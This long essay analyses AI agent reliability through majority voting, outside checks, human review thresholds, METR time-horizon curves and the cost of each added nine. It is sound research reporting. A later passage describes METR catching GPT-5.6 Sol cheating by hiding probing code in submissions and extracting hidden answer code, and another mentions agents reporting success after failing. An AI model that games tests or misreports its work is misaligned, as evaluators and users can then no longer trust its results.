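In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) examined the failures that remain after a vote. They filled nine templates for school-level maths problems with different names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. To keep the cost down, they generated a single pool of 16 to 40 answers for each question and drew all the votes from it.

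In three combinations of model and template, a single value in the question accounted for most of the failures:

- Qwen made 86% of its errors on a problem about coffee when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. It converted a cup of water into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.
- gpt-oss made 82% of its errors on a problem about golf balls when two-sevenths of them were blue. It calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
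- Gemini made 81% of its errors on a problem about fruit when one of the numbers was 35. It got 35 × 43 wrong.

These are some of the clearest cases, and some combinations did not follow this pattern. On one template, Gemini was still wrong 2.6% of the time with 16 votes, and its failures were spread fairly evenly over the possible values.

As the researchers added votes, the errors became more concentrated, because voting removes a slip that occurs in one answer out of 16 but keeps a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Error rates on some templates were still very low with voting. On one problem, for example, they were 0.025% for gpt-oss and 0.061% for Qwen with 16 votes. Voting can therefore provide several nines of reliability on work like this, but more votes are unlikely to fix the remaining failures.

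Failures are easier to find when they cluster. The group searched for them with the cross-entropy method, which begins by choosing names and numbers at random and noting which questions the model gets wrong. In the next round it more often picks the values that appeared in those failures, and after ten rounds it samples mostly from the region where the model fails. Between 10% and 50% of the questions, depending on the setting, still come from the original random mix so that the search doesn't miss other failures.

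The sample now contains far too many hard questions, so each failure has to count for less. Suppose the fraction two-sevenths would normally appear in one question out of 20, but the method has used it in half of them. Such questions are then ten times too common, so each failure on one counts as a tenth of a failure. The weighted total gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate on ordinary questions.

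For Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 votes, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. A run is one question with its whole vote, so it can take up to 16 calls to the model. The next best combination of model and template cut the number of runs by a factor of 17, and most cut it by somewhat more than a factor of two. With only four votes, the reduction in runs for Gemini on the same problem almost disappeared because random slips made up more of the failures.

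Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest using the clusters to fix the model, by training it on the questions it fails or by adding a safeguard for them. This is closer to Karpathy's patching than to von Neumann's copying. It also requires a list of the ways questions can vary and a right answer to each question. A maths template provides both, but an airline's customers can write whatever they like.

One proposal for reducing shared errors in MAKER is to reword the prompt or mix in different models so that the votes become more independent. That might well have helped on move 10,241, where the model misread a list. It seems less promising for gpt-oss, since rewording a question about golf balls leaves the same fraction to calculate, which a calculator would get right every time.

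### Checks from outside the model

The calculator works because its errors are independent of the model's. An outside check applies the same principle to testing an answer instead of producing it. A test suite runs a program and compares its behaviour with what the developers expect, a proof checker confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, and a database can show whether a reservation exists.

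A check of this kind can catch systematic failures that voting misses. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer wins the vote, but a good test rejects it. The system still can't do the task, but it can stop and ask for help. In the example where 1% of inputs always fail, a perfect check would turn that 1% from silent errors into requests for human help.

Real tests miss some faulty programs. Suppose a model writes a faulty program 5% of the time, at random, and the tests reject 90% of faulty programs and no good ones. If the model tries again whenever the tests fail, about 0.5% of the programs that pass will be faulty, a gain of one nine. Further retries don't add to that gain, and when the model can't solve the problem, they make it more likely that a faulty program will be accepted. If it writes a different wrong program each time, each attempt has a 10% chance of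 passing the tests, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65%. A developer should therefore limit the number of retries and hand the problem to a person after repeated failures.

Porting a program to another language suits this approach, as in the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so tests of the old program's behaviour can check the new one too. With an entirely new program, someone has to decide what it should do before anyone can test it. Even in a port, tests reveal only the differences that somebody thought to test for.

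Asking a second language model to check the first takes less work than writing tests, and it works for tasks that have none, but the check is less independent than it looks. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the grader marked it as right. The grader also underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong. A model checking an agent's work would therefore miss some errors and reject some good work.

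### Tasks without a cheap check

Liang sorts work by how new it is to the agent and by how easily a machine can check the result. Routine bug fixes are familiar and come with tests, so an agent can do them alone. A new algorithm with a test suite is harder, but the agent can keep trying until the tests pass. A standard report is also familiar, but someone has to read it to check it. Product strategy and frontier research are new and hard to check, and need the most human effort.

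His argument relies on a model with assumed parameters, and his simulations show what follows from those assumptions but don't test them. In one version, where a tenth of decisions are new to the agent, fully automatic checking reduces human effort by about three-quarters. The rest remains because a test can show whether a program does what its owner asked for, but the owner still has to work out what to ask for.

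Strategy, design and writing are his examples of work with no easy way to check it. Many ordinary agent tasks are also hard to check, including some that look easy. The testers who run τ-bench know what the airline's database should contain at the end of each task, but a real airline doesn't. The airline can confirm from its database that a booking exists, that the fare is correct and that the customer paid, but not that the customer meant to book the Tuesday flight. The Six Sigma Agent's tasks have the same problem. A program can add up an invoice again, but it can't easily tell whether a clause in a contract removes a limit on liability. If it could, the company could use that program instead of the agent.

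Even when an answer can be checked, the check may be slow or expensive. A company finds out whether a sales forecast was right only after acting on it. In such cases the system needs another way to determine which answers to accept.

### Handing uncertain cases to people

An agent's owner can accept the answers that look safe and send the others to a person. A stricter threshold for accepting answers means fewer errors among the automated cases but more work for people. The threshold can be based on the agents' votes. In one of the Six Sigma Agent's examples, the agents split 3–2 over how serious a security problem was, which prompted a human review.

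If a model has a 5% error rate and its errors are random, taking five votes looks like an excellent trade-off. The table compares this model with the one that always fails on 1% of inputs, assuming the latter gives the same wrong answer each time.

| Votes needed to accept an answer | Share automated, random errors | Error rate, random errors | Share automated, 1% always fail | Error rate, 1% always fail |
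|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 100% | 0.12% | 100% | 1.06% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.003% | 98.5% | 1.02% |
| All 5 | 77.4% | 0.00004% | 81.7% | 1.22% |

Handing about 2% of cases to a person gains more than one and a half nines when errors are random, but practically nothing when they are systematic. With systematic errors, requiring a unanimous vote even raises the error rate among the automated cases. It sends 18% of cases to a person, including many with good answers, while the systematic errors all get through because the votes for them are always unanimous.

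Voting works better when the model's wrong answers vary than when it repeats the same one, because the votes then scatter and the case goes to a person. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. The agent's stated confidence is another possible signal, though in the Princeton group's tests it barely separated successes from failures for the most accurate agent.

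Jobs with more steps are also more likely to be interrupted for human review. The Six Sigma Agent's votes were contested on about 11% of actions, and one of its example jobs had eight actions. If contested votes were independent and each one went to a person, about 61% of such jobs would be interrupted at least once. That may be acceptable for contracts, where a lawyer would otherwise read everything, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work through the night.

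Waymo's cars can rely on remote staff because they rarely need help and because a dark traffic signal is easy to recognise as a problem. When an agent confidently misreads a fare rule, there is no obvious sign that anything is wrong. To find such errors, its owner has to check a random sample of the answers that received unanimous votes.

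## How success falls as tasks get longer

The pⁿ formula can't establish how fast real agents' success falls as tasks get longer, because agents repair some errors and repeat others. Measuring the decline requires tests, and the best-known data come from METR, which publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. An agent that works unattended may need a success rate of 99% or more. Estimating a 99% horizon from METR's figures requires assuming a shape for the decline. For a leading model of early 2026, the estimate ranges from a few seconds to ten minutes, depending on the shape assumed.

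### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon at a given success rate is the length of task it completes about that often. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so it reflects a task's difficulty more than how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

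METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they work on its tasks. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. The first version of the task set had 170 tasks and the current one has 228, with lengths from about a second to more than 20 hours. A program can score the results.

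The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

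horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

This is a logistic curve when task length is on a logarithmic scale. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Since 1/p − 1 is a quarter at 80%, the slope that connects the two horizons is about 0.595.

### A half-life for agents

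The logistic curve describes the data but doesn't explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Its chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life.

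On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the pⁿ formula, with n as the number of minutes a human would need instead of the number of steps. Ord took the model's fit to the data as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord's model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, which is about a third of it at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is within the margin of error.

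Ord offered a constant hazard rate as a starting assumption and noticed that the people in METR's data didn't fit it. With a half-life of an hour and a half, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

### Hazard that falls during a task

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model how long patients survive or machines last. It adds a shape parameter, k, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

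success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next part.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. He estimates it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, though half-hearted attempts by METR's recruits may have distorted the human figure. Newer and larger models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear trend. Hamilton warns that the two parameters are correlated and that the estimates for older models are unreliable because those models failed almost every task.

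Ord accepted the result a few days later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he writes that he was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model, with a typical value of about 0.6. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

A falling hazard means that agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than a half-life would suggest, and worse on shorter ones, which matters more for reliability. When failures are rare, the failure rate is roughly proportional to (t/h)^k. With k at 1, a tenfold increase in a model's horizon cuts its failure rate on a short task tenfold, adding one nine. With k at 0.6, the same increase cuts the failure rate only fourfold, and adding a full nine takes a horizon about 46 times as long. If Hamilton is right about k, the growth in METR's headline figure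 has improved reliability on short tasks much less than pⁿ would predict.

### Whether agents really get safer as they go

Hamilton reads the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems along the way. Ord's first paper had raised a more mundane explanation, that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if no single task has one. This could explain METR's curves, which compare success on short tasks with success on long ones rather than following an agent through a task.

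Suppose an agent is given equal numbers of two kinds of task, and its chance of failing in each hour is 50% on the harder kind and 5% on the easier kind. In the first hour, 27.5% of its runs fail. Most of the remaining runs are on easier tasks, so the failure rate among runs still going drops to about 20% in the second hour and 15% in the third, even though the agent is no more reliable on either kind of task.

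METR's data contain a lot of this kind of mixing. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Hamilton also acknowledges that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder, which makes the effects of length and difficulty hard to separate. The value of k still helps predict success on METR's mix of tasks, but it is weak evidence that an agent three hours into a job is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

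### From 12 hours to 99%

The three curves give very different 99% horizons for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is almost exactly METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

If a model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time depends on the curve assumed. Under constant hazard, that length is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145, of 12 hours, which is about 10 minutes. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the fraction is 0.0145 raised to the power 1/0.6, or 0.00086, which gives 37 seconds. For METR's logistic curve, 1/p − 1 is 1/99 at p = 0.99, and with a slope of 0.595 the fraction is 0.00044, which gives 19 seconds.

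| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 10 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 12 h | 1 h 49 min | 37 s |
| Logistic, slope of Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |

The constant-hazard figure can be set aside for Opus 4.6, because the constant-hazard assumption already fails at 80% reliability, where it predicts a horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes. The alternative curves METR tried at most doubled the 80% horizons of recent models, which would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes.

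The other two rows don't compare the Weibull and logistic curves fairly, because the logistic slope comes from Opus 4.6 while the Weibull uses k = 0.6, a typical value for earlier models. METR has also fitted a Weibull curve to Opus 4.6. Its figures imply horizons of about 11 hours 10 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 8 minutes at 80%, so k is about 0.5 and the 99% horizon is about 8 seconds. When both curves are based on Opus 4.6, the Weibull gives the shorter 99% horizon.

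The gap is much wider with Hamilton's fits. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that under the logistic curve. (Hamilton's post gives two figures for the gap at 99.9%, ten times and a hundred times, and the first is presumably a slip for 99%.) Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

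### Why the data can't choose

The Weibull and logistic curves are nearly the same between success rates of about 20% and 80%, a range that covers most of what METR can measure. Hamilton compared them with a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, and each curve scored better for seven models. METR instead left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The Weibull and the ordinary logistic did about equally well, but a logistic with the same slope for all models did best, which suggests that METR has too few tasks to estimate a reliable slope for each model.

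The two curves diverge on very easy tasks, where failures are so rare that measuring them takes many tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families.

The few failures on easy tasks also strongly affect the fit. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve had been nearly flat to fit those failures and could now be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to four or five minutes. An estimate of the 99% horizon from METR's curve therefore depends heavily on a handful of short tasks,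 some of which the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to length.

It's also possible that no smooth curve of this kind is right. METR tried a curve that assumes a model fails at least one attempt in 200, however short the task, an assumption loosely based on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial work. The success rate on that curve never exceeds 99.5%, so there is no 99.9% horizon.

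METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a list of cautions for METR, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be broken or wrongly marked for the measurement to work. If 2% were, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

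The 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement, because two parameters have to fit the whole curve. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short ones. This may partly explain the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first measured the model, it had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

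METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the ones it measures. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord points out that if horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard must be falling by that factor throughout the task, whichever curve is right. But growth rates at 50% and 80% are weak evidence for the growth rate at 99%.

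### The latest horizons

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, although the writer Ramez Naam gives it as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes using METR's 80% figure, or ten minutes using Naam's. Either is more than ten times the 99% horizon for Opus 4.6, even though a 50% horizon of 16 hours is only a third longer than Opus 4.6's. Such a large jump is probably due more to the extrapolation than to the models.

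METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that "extremely noisy" is meant literally.

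Much of the uncertainty comes from the long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR thinks four in five of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for errors in the estimates might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and raise its 80% horizon somewhat, though METR isn't confident in the correction. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the model's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did unusually well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

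METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR scored the cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours if it scored them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable.

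The lower number is the relevant one for someone who wants dependable work, because an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the job. But it doesn't measure whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating, and it depends on METR catching every cheat.

In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, far too few to estimate a success rate of 80%, let alone 99%. In METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and writes that the length of task that models can complete is doubling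 every 3.6 months. He adds that no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement. This account is second-hand, and the one-week figure presumably refers to a 50% success rate.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview. He argued that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's description of its own measurements agrees with his point about the missing data. The original author warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

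### Real research work

METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in being self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. They need no knowledge of a particular company, and most involve software. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and one estimate puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

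Naam argues that horizons are far shorter even for research inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on its researchers' own tasks, from which he inferred that their 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. Using data OpenAI released in November, he estimates a horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the gap for OpenAI widened between June and October.

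Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure length. METR's two-hour task is one that would take a newly hired contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the code might finish it in perhaps a tenth of that time, by an estimate Naam cites. OpenAI's figures refer to work in its own systems, so the same task may count as a much shorter one there. This difference could explain up to a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

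OpenAI presents the same data as rapid progress in *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the success rate rises from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These numbers and Naam's can both be right. We can fit METR's curve to each month's two points, placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

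| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, which made the curve flatter. The 80% figures are extrapolated from longer tasks and have the weaknesses described above, but they are close to Naam's. If they are roughly right, METR's expectation that horizons at all success rates will grow together didn't hold for this work.

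The comparison over time has another weakness. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more suitable work, which raises the success rate, while those who come to trust agents may delegate harder work, which lowers it. The mix matters because success varied widely by type of task. Without help, the agents completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

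## What it costs to lower an error rate

The slow growth of the 80% horizon at OpenAI fits the common saying that the last few nines are the hardest. But the saying can mean at least three things, and they imply that very different amounts of resources are needed to lower an error rate.

### Three cost laws

Let ε be the failure rate and E the total effort spent on reducing it, whether in money, working hours or computing. In the mildest case, effort grows with the logarithm of 1/ε:

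E = c × log₁₀(1/ε)

Every nine then costs the same amount, c, as Karpathy says it does.

In a power law, the failure rate falls as a power of the total effort:

ε = k × E^(−α)

Gaining a nine requires multiplying the total effort by 10^(1/α), which is 10 if α is 1 and 100 if α is 0.5.

Finally, some errors may be beyond the method altogether. If f is the share of tasks that fail no matter how much anyone spends, then

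ε = f + k × E^(−α)

and f is a floor. The table shows what each law implies if the first nine costs $1 million.

| Failure rate | Same cost per nine | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 0.5 | α = 1, floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1% | $2 million | $10 million | $100 million | $19 million |
| 0.1% | $3 million | $100 million | $10 billion | impossible |
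| 0.01% | $4 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion | impossible |

These laws are easy to confuse in practice because under all of them each percentage point takes more work than the one before. Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, going from 98% to 99% takes about four times as much as going from 94% to 95%, because the first step halves the failures and the second removes only a sixth of them.

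Growing budgets can make progress look steady even when each nine costs more than the last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. If α were 1, each nine would cost ten times as much as the last, but budgets growing at that rate would still buy one about every 22 months. So nines could arrive at regular intervals, as Karpathy says, even if he is wrong that each takes the same work.

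The floor on a task's error rate depends on the method used to reduce errors. Taking a majority vote among five answers can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, but giving the model a calculator might. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before, however much computing they used to answer. Someone who only pays for longer answers will therefore hit a floor that further training can lower.

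### Why rare failures are expensive to find

The long tail is a reason to expect each additional nine to take more work, because rarer failures take longer to find. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, running a million tasks gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about three million. Once someone has found the failure, an engineer may be able to repair it in an afternoon, just like a common one.

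Suppose a product has ten kinds of failure that each occur once in 1,000 tasks, ten that each occur once in 10,000, ten that each occur once in 100,000, and so on. Together, these failures affect about 1.1% of tasks. The engineers fix the most common ones first.

| Kinds of failure repaired | Failure rate left | Tasks per occurrence of the last kinds repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | – |
| 10 | 0.11% | 1,000 |
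| 20 | 0.011% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 0.0011% | 100,000 |
| 40 | 0.00011% | 1,000,000 |

Each additional nine takes ten repairs, but finding the faults to repair takes ten times as much testing as it did for the previous nine, as in a power law with α = 1. Whether each nine takes more work than the last therefore depends on whether we count the patches made to a car or the miles driven to test it.

Each nine is harder to gain if rare failures come in more varieties than common ones. Suppose each tenfold step down in frequency has √10 (about three) times as many kinds of failure as the step before. A nine then takes two steps instead of one. It requires ten times as many repairs as the previous nine and a hundred times as many tasks, so discovery follows a power law with α = 0.5. If each step has ten times as many kinds, every step contributes equally to the failure rate, and fixing all the failures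 in one step hardly lowers it. The work needed to gain a nine depends on how many kinds of rare failure exist, and developers can't know that before they have looked for them.

The cost of finding a failure depends on who notices it. An airline whose agent handles a million requests a month will probably see a one-in-a-million failure within a few months without paying anything extra. But if the agent reports success when it has failed, someone has to read the records to find the failure. At a dollar per record, finding a one-in-a-thousand failure costs about $1,000, and a one-in-a-million failure about $1 million.

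Searching where failures are likely, as the Carnegie Mellon group did for maths errors, can reduce the work required if the failures have something in common.

### Conventional software

Software companies faced this problem long before language models. In a 1984 paper in IBM's research journal, Edward Adams assumed that each software defect causes problems at its own rate. He found that most of the benefit of fixing defects before they affect a customer comes from a fairly small number that cause problems often, and that people find these early in the program's life. After some hundreds of months of use, most newly found defects cause problems so rarely that he thought typical customers should install a fix only after the defect had caused them a problem.

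One reason to delay fixing a rare fault is that the fix can introduce a new one. For example, a repair might remove a failure that occurs once in a million tasks but have a 5% chance of introducing one that occurs once in 10,000. On average, that repair would add five failures per million tasks and remove one. The error rate can therefore stop falling even when engineers know how to repair every fault they find, unless they also get better at making repairs.

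Developers often can't change one behaviour of an AI model in isolation. Training a model to handle an unusual refund may alter how it handles ordinary ones. A rule in the surrounding software is safer in this respect because it can apply only to the unusual refund.

Google's engineers describe a much steeper rise in cost than Karpathy does. They write that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. If an increment means a nine, this is a power law with α of about 0.5. But they base the claim on experience, give no data, and don't say that an increment means a nine.

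Google divides the cost into spare equipment, which can take over when a machine breaks or needs maintenance, and the new features that engineers don't build because they are reducing risk. Only the second part applies easily to agents, since a spare copy of an agent makes the same mistakes as the original.

### Training better models

The oldest evidence for AI models concerns the computing used in training. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered 1,058 research papers and compared models' error rates with the computing they used. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, computing grew as roughly the ninth power of 1/ε, with a 95% confidence interval from the seventh power to almost the fourteenth. In the notation above, α was about 0.11. Halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computing, and adding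 a full nine would have taken a billion times as much.

Their theoretical argument gives a less steep increase in computing, though still a steep one. Statistical theory implies that a model's typical error can fall no faster than one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. The model also has to grow in proportion to the data, and since the computing needed for training is proportional to the model's size times the number of examples, it rises at least sixteenfold. Computing therefore grows at least as the fourth power of 1/ε, so each additional nine takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the last. This theory concerns errors in predicting a quantity, so it applies only by analogy to the share of photographs that a model gets wrong.

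The same paper gives an example of an error floor. In a simulation, ten of a thousand possible factors determined the answer. One model used nine of the right factors and one wrong one. It improved quickly with a few examples and then stopped, because no amount of data could make up for the missing factor. A model that included all thousand factors had no such limit, but it needed 1,500 examples to do as well as a model with exactly the right ten did with 15. A standard technique that pushes a model to rely on few factors cut the number of examples from 1,500 to 175, but it reduced the computing needed by much less.

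Thompson and colleagues then projected the cost of further progress. The best ImageNet error rate in their data was 11.5%. Training a model with a 5% error rate would cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost about 10²⁰ dollars. These projections use a steeper fit, close to the fourteenth power, based on the hardware that researchers reported. The group also fitted a curve on which computing grows exponentially with 1/ε. It matched the data on existing models about equally well, but it put the cost of the next nine, a 1% error rate, at 10¹¹² dollars, which is 92 orders of magnitude higher.

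The group expected developers to find more efficient methods or stop improving their systems, not to pay either sum. It estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing, so the cost of reaching a given error rate was already falling in 2020.

Public figures on training current models are of little use for estimating the cost of another nine. Epoch AI reports that its capability index, which combines scores on many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training costs rose 3.5-fold a year. But a one-point rise in the index doesn't correspond to a fixed cut in the failure rate on any task. Better methods also contributed to the rise, so comparing the two trends wouldn't isolate the return on computing.

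### Paying more per answer

A company that uses someone else's model doesn't pay for training directly. It can pay for a bigger model or longer reasoning, and there is better evidence on how much this lowers the error rate.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three benchmarks with different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition maths problems modelled on the AIME exam, and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software). Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

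The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 on the maths. The estimate for software was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval (0.68 to 32) includes the possibility that prices rose. Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. New records usually come from models that are larger or reason for longer.

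Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how scores change with spending at a fixed date, and over time at fixed spending. They expressed scores as the odds of success, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. When failures are rare, multiplying the odds by ten is the same as cutting the failure rate tenfold, so we can convert their results into nines. The conversion assumes their price logarithms are base 10, as their other results imply.

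| Benchmark | Effect of tenfold spending on the odds | Extra spending for one nine | Wait for one nine at constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | × 1.8 | 11,000-fold | 3.4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | × 2.1 | 1,400-fold | 2.6 years |
| Maths problems | × 4.5 | 34-fold | 1 year |

In the power law, α ranges from about 0.25 for the science questions to 0.65 for the maths. A nine is therefore very expensive to buy at any given moment but costs little if one waits. The waits are of the same order as Karpathy's 20 to 30 months per nine at Tesla.

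These figures are only a rough guide. They compare different models, so they don't show what one model gains from a larger budget. The scores behind them are mostly far below 99%, and a law that holds between 40% and 90% may not hold above 90%. A mistake in the answer key would also set a minimum measured error rate that no amount of spending could lower.

Higher spending explains about half of the measured progress on the science questions, but much less on maths and software. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar pattern for long tasks. As it tightened the limit on what a model could cost, some models dropped out, but the length of task that the rest could complete still doubled about every three months. It cautions that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and so look cheaper than they are.

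### How fast prices are falling

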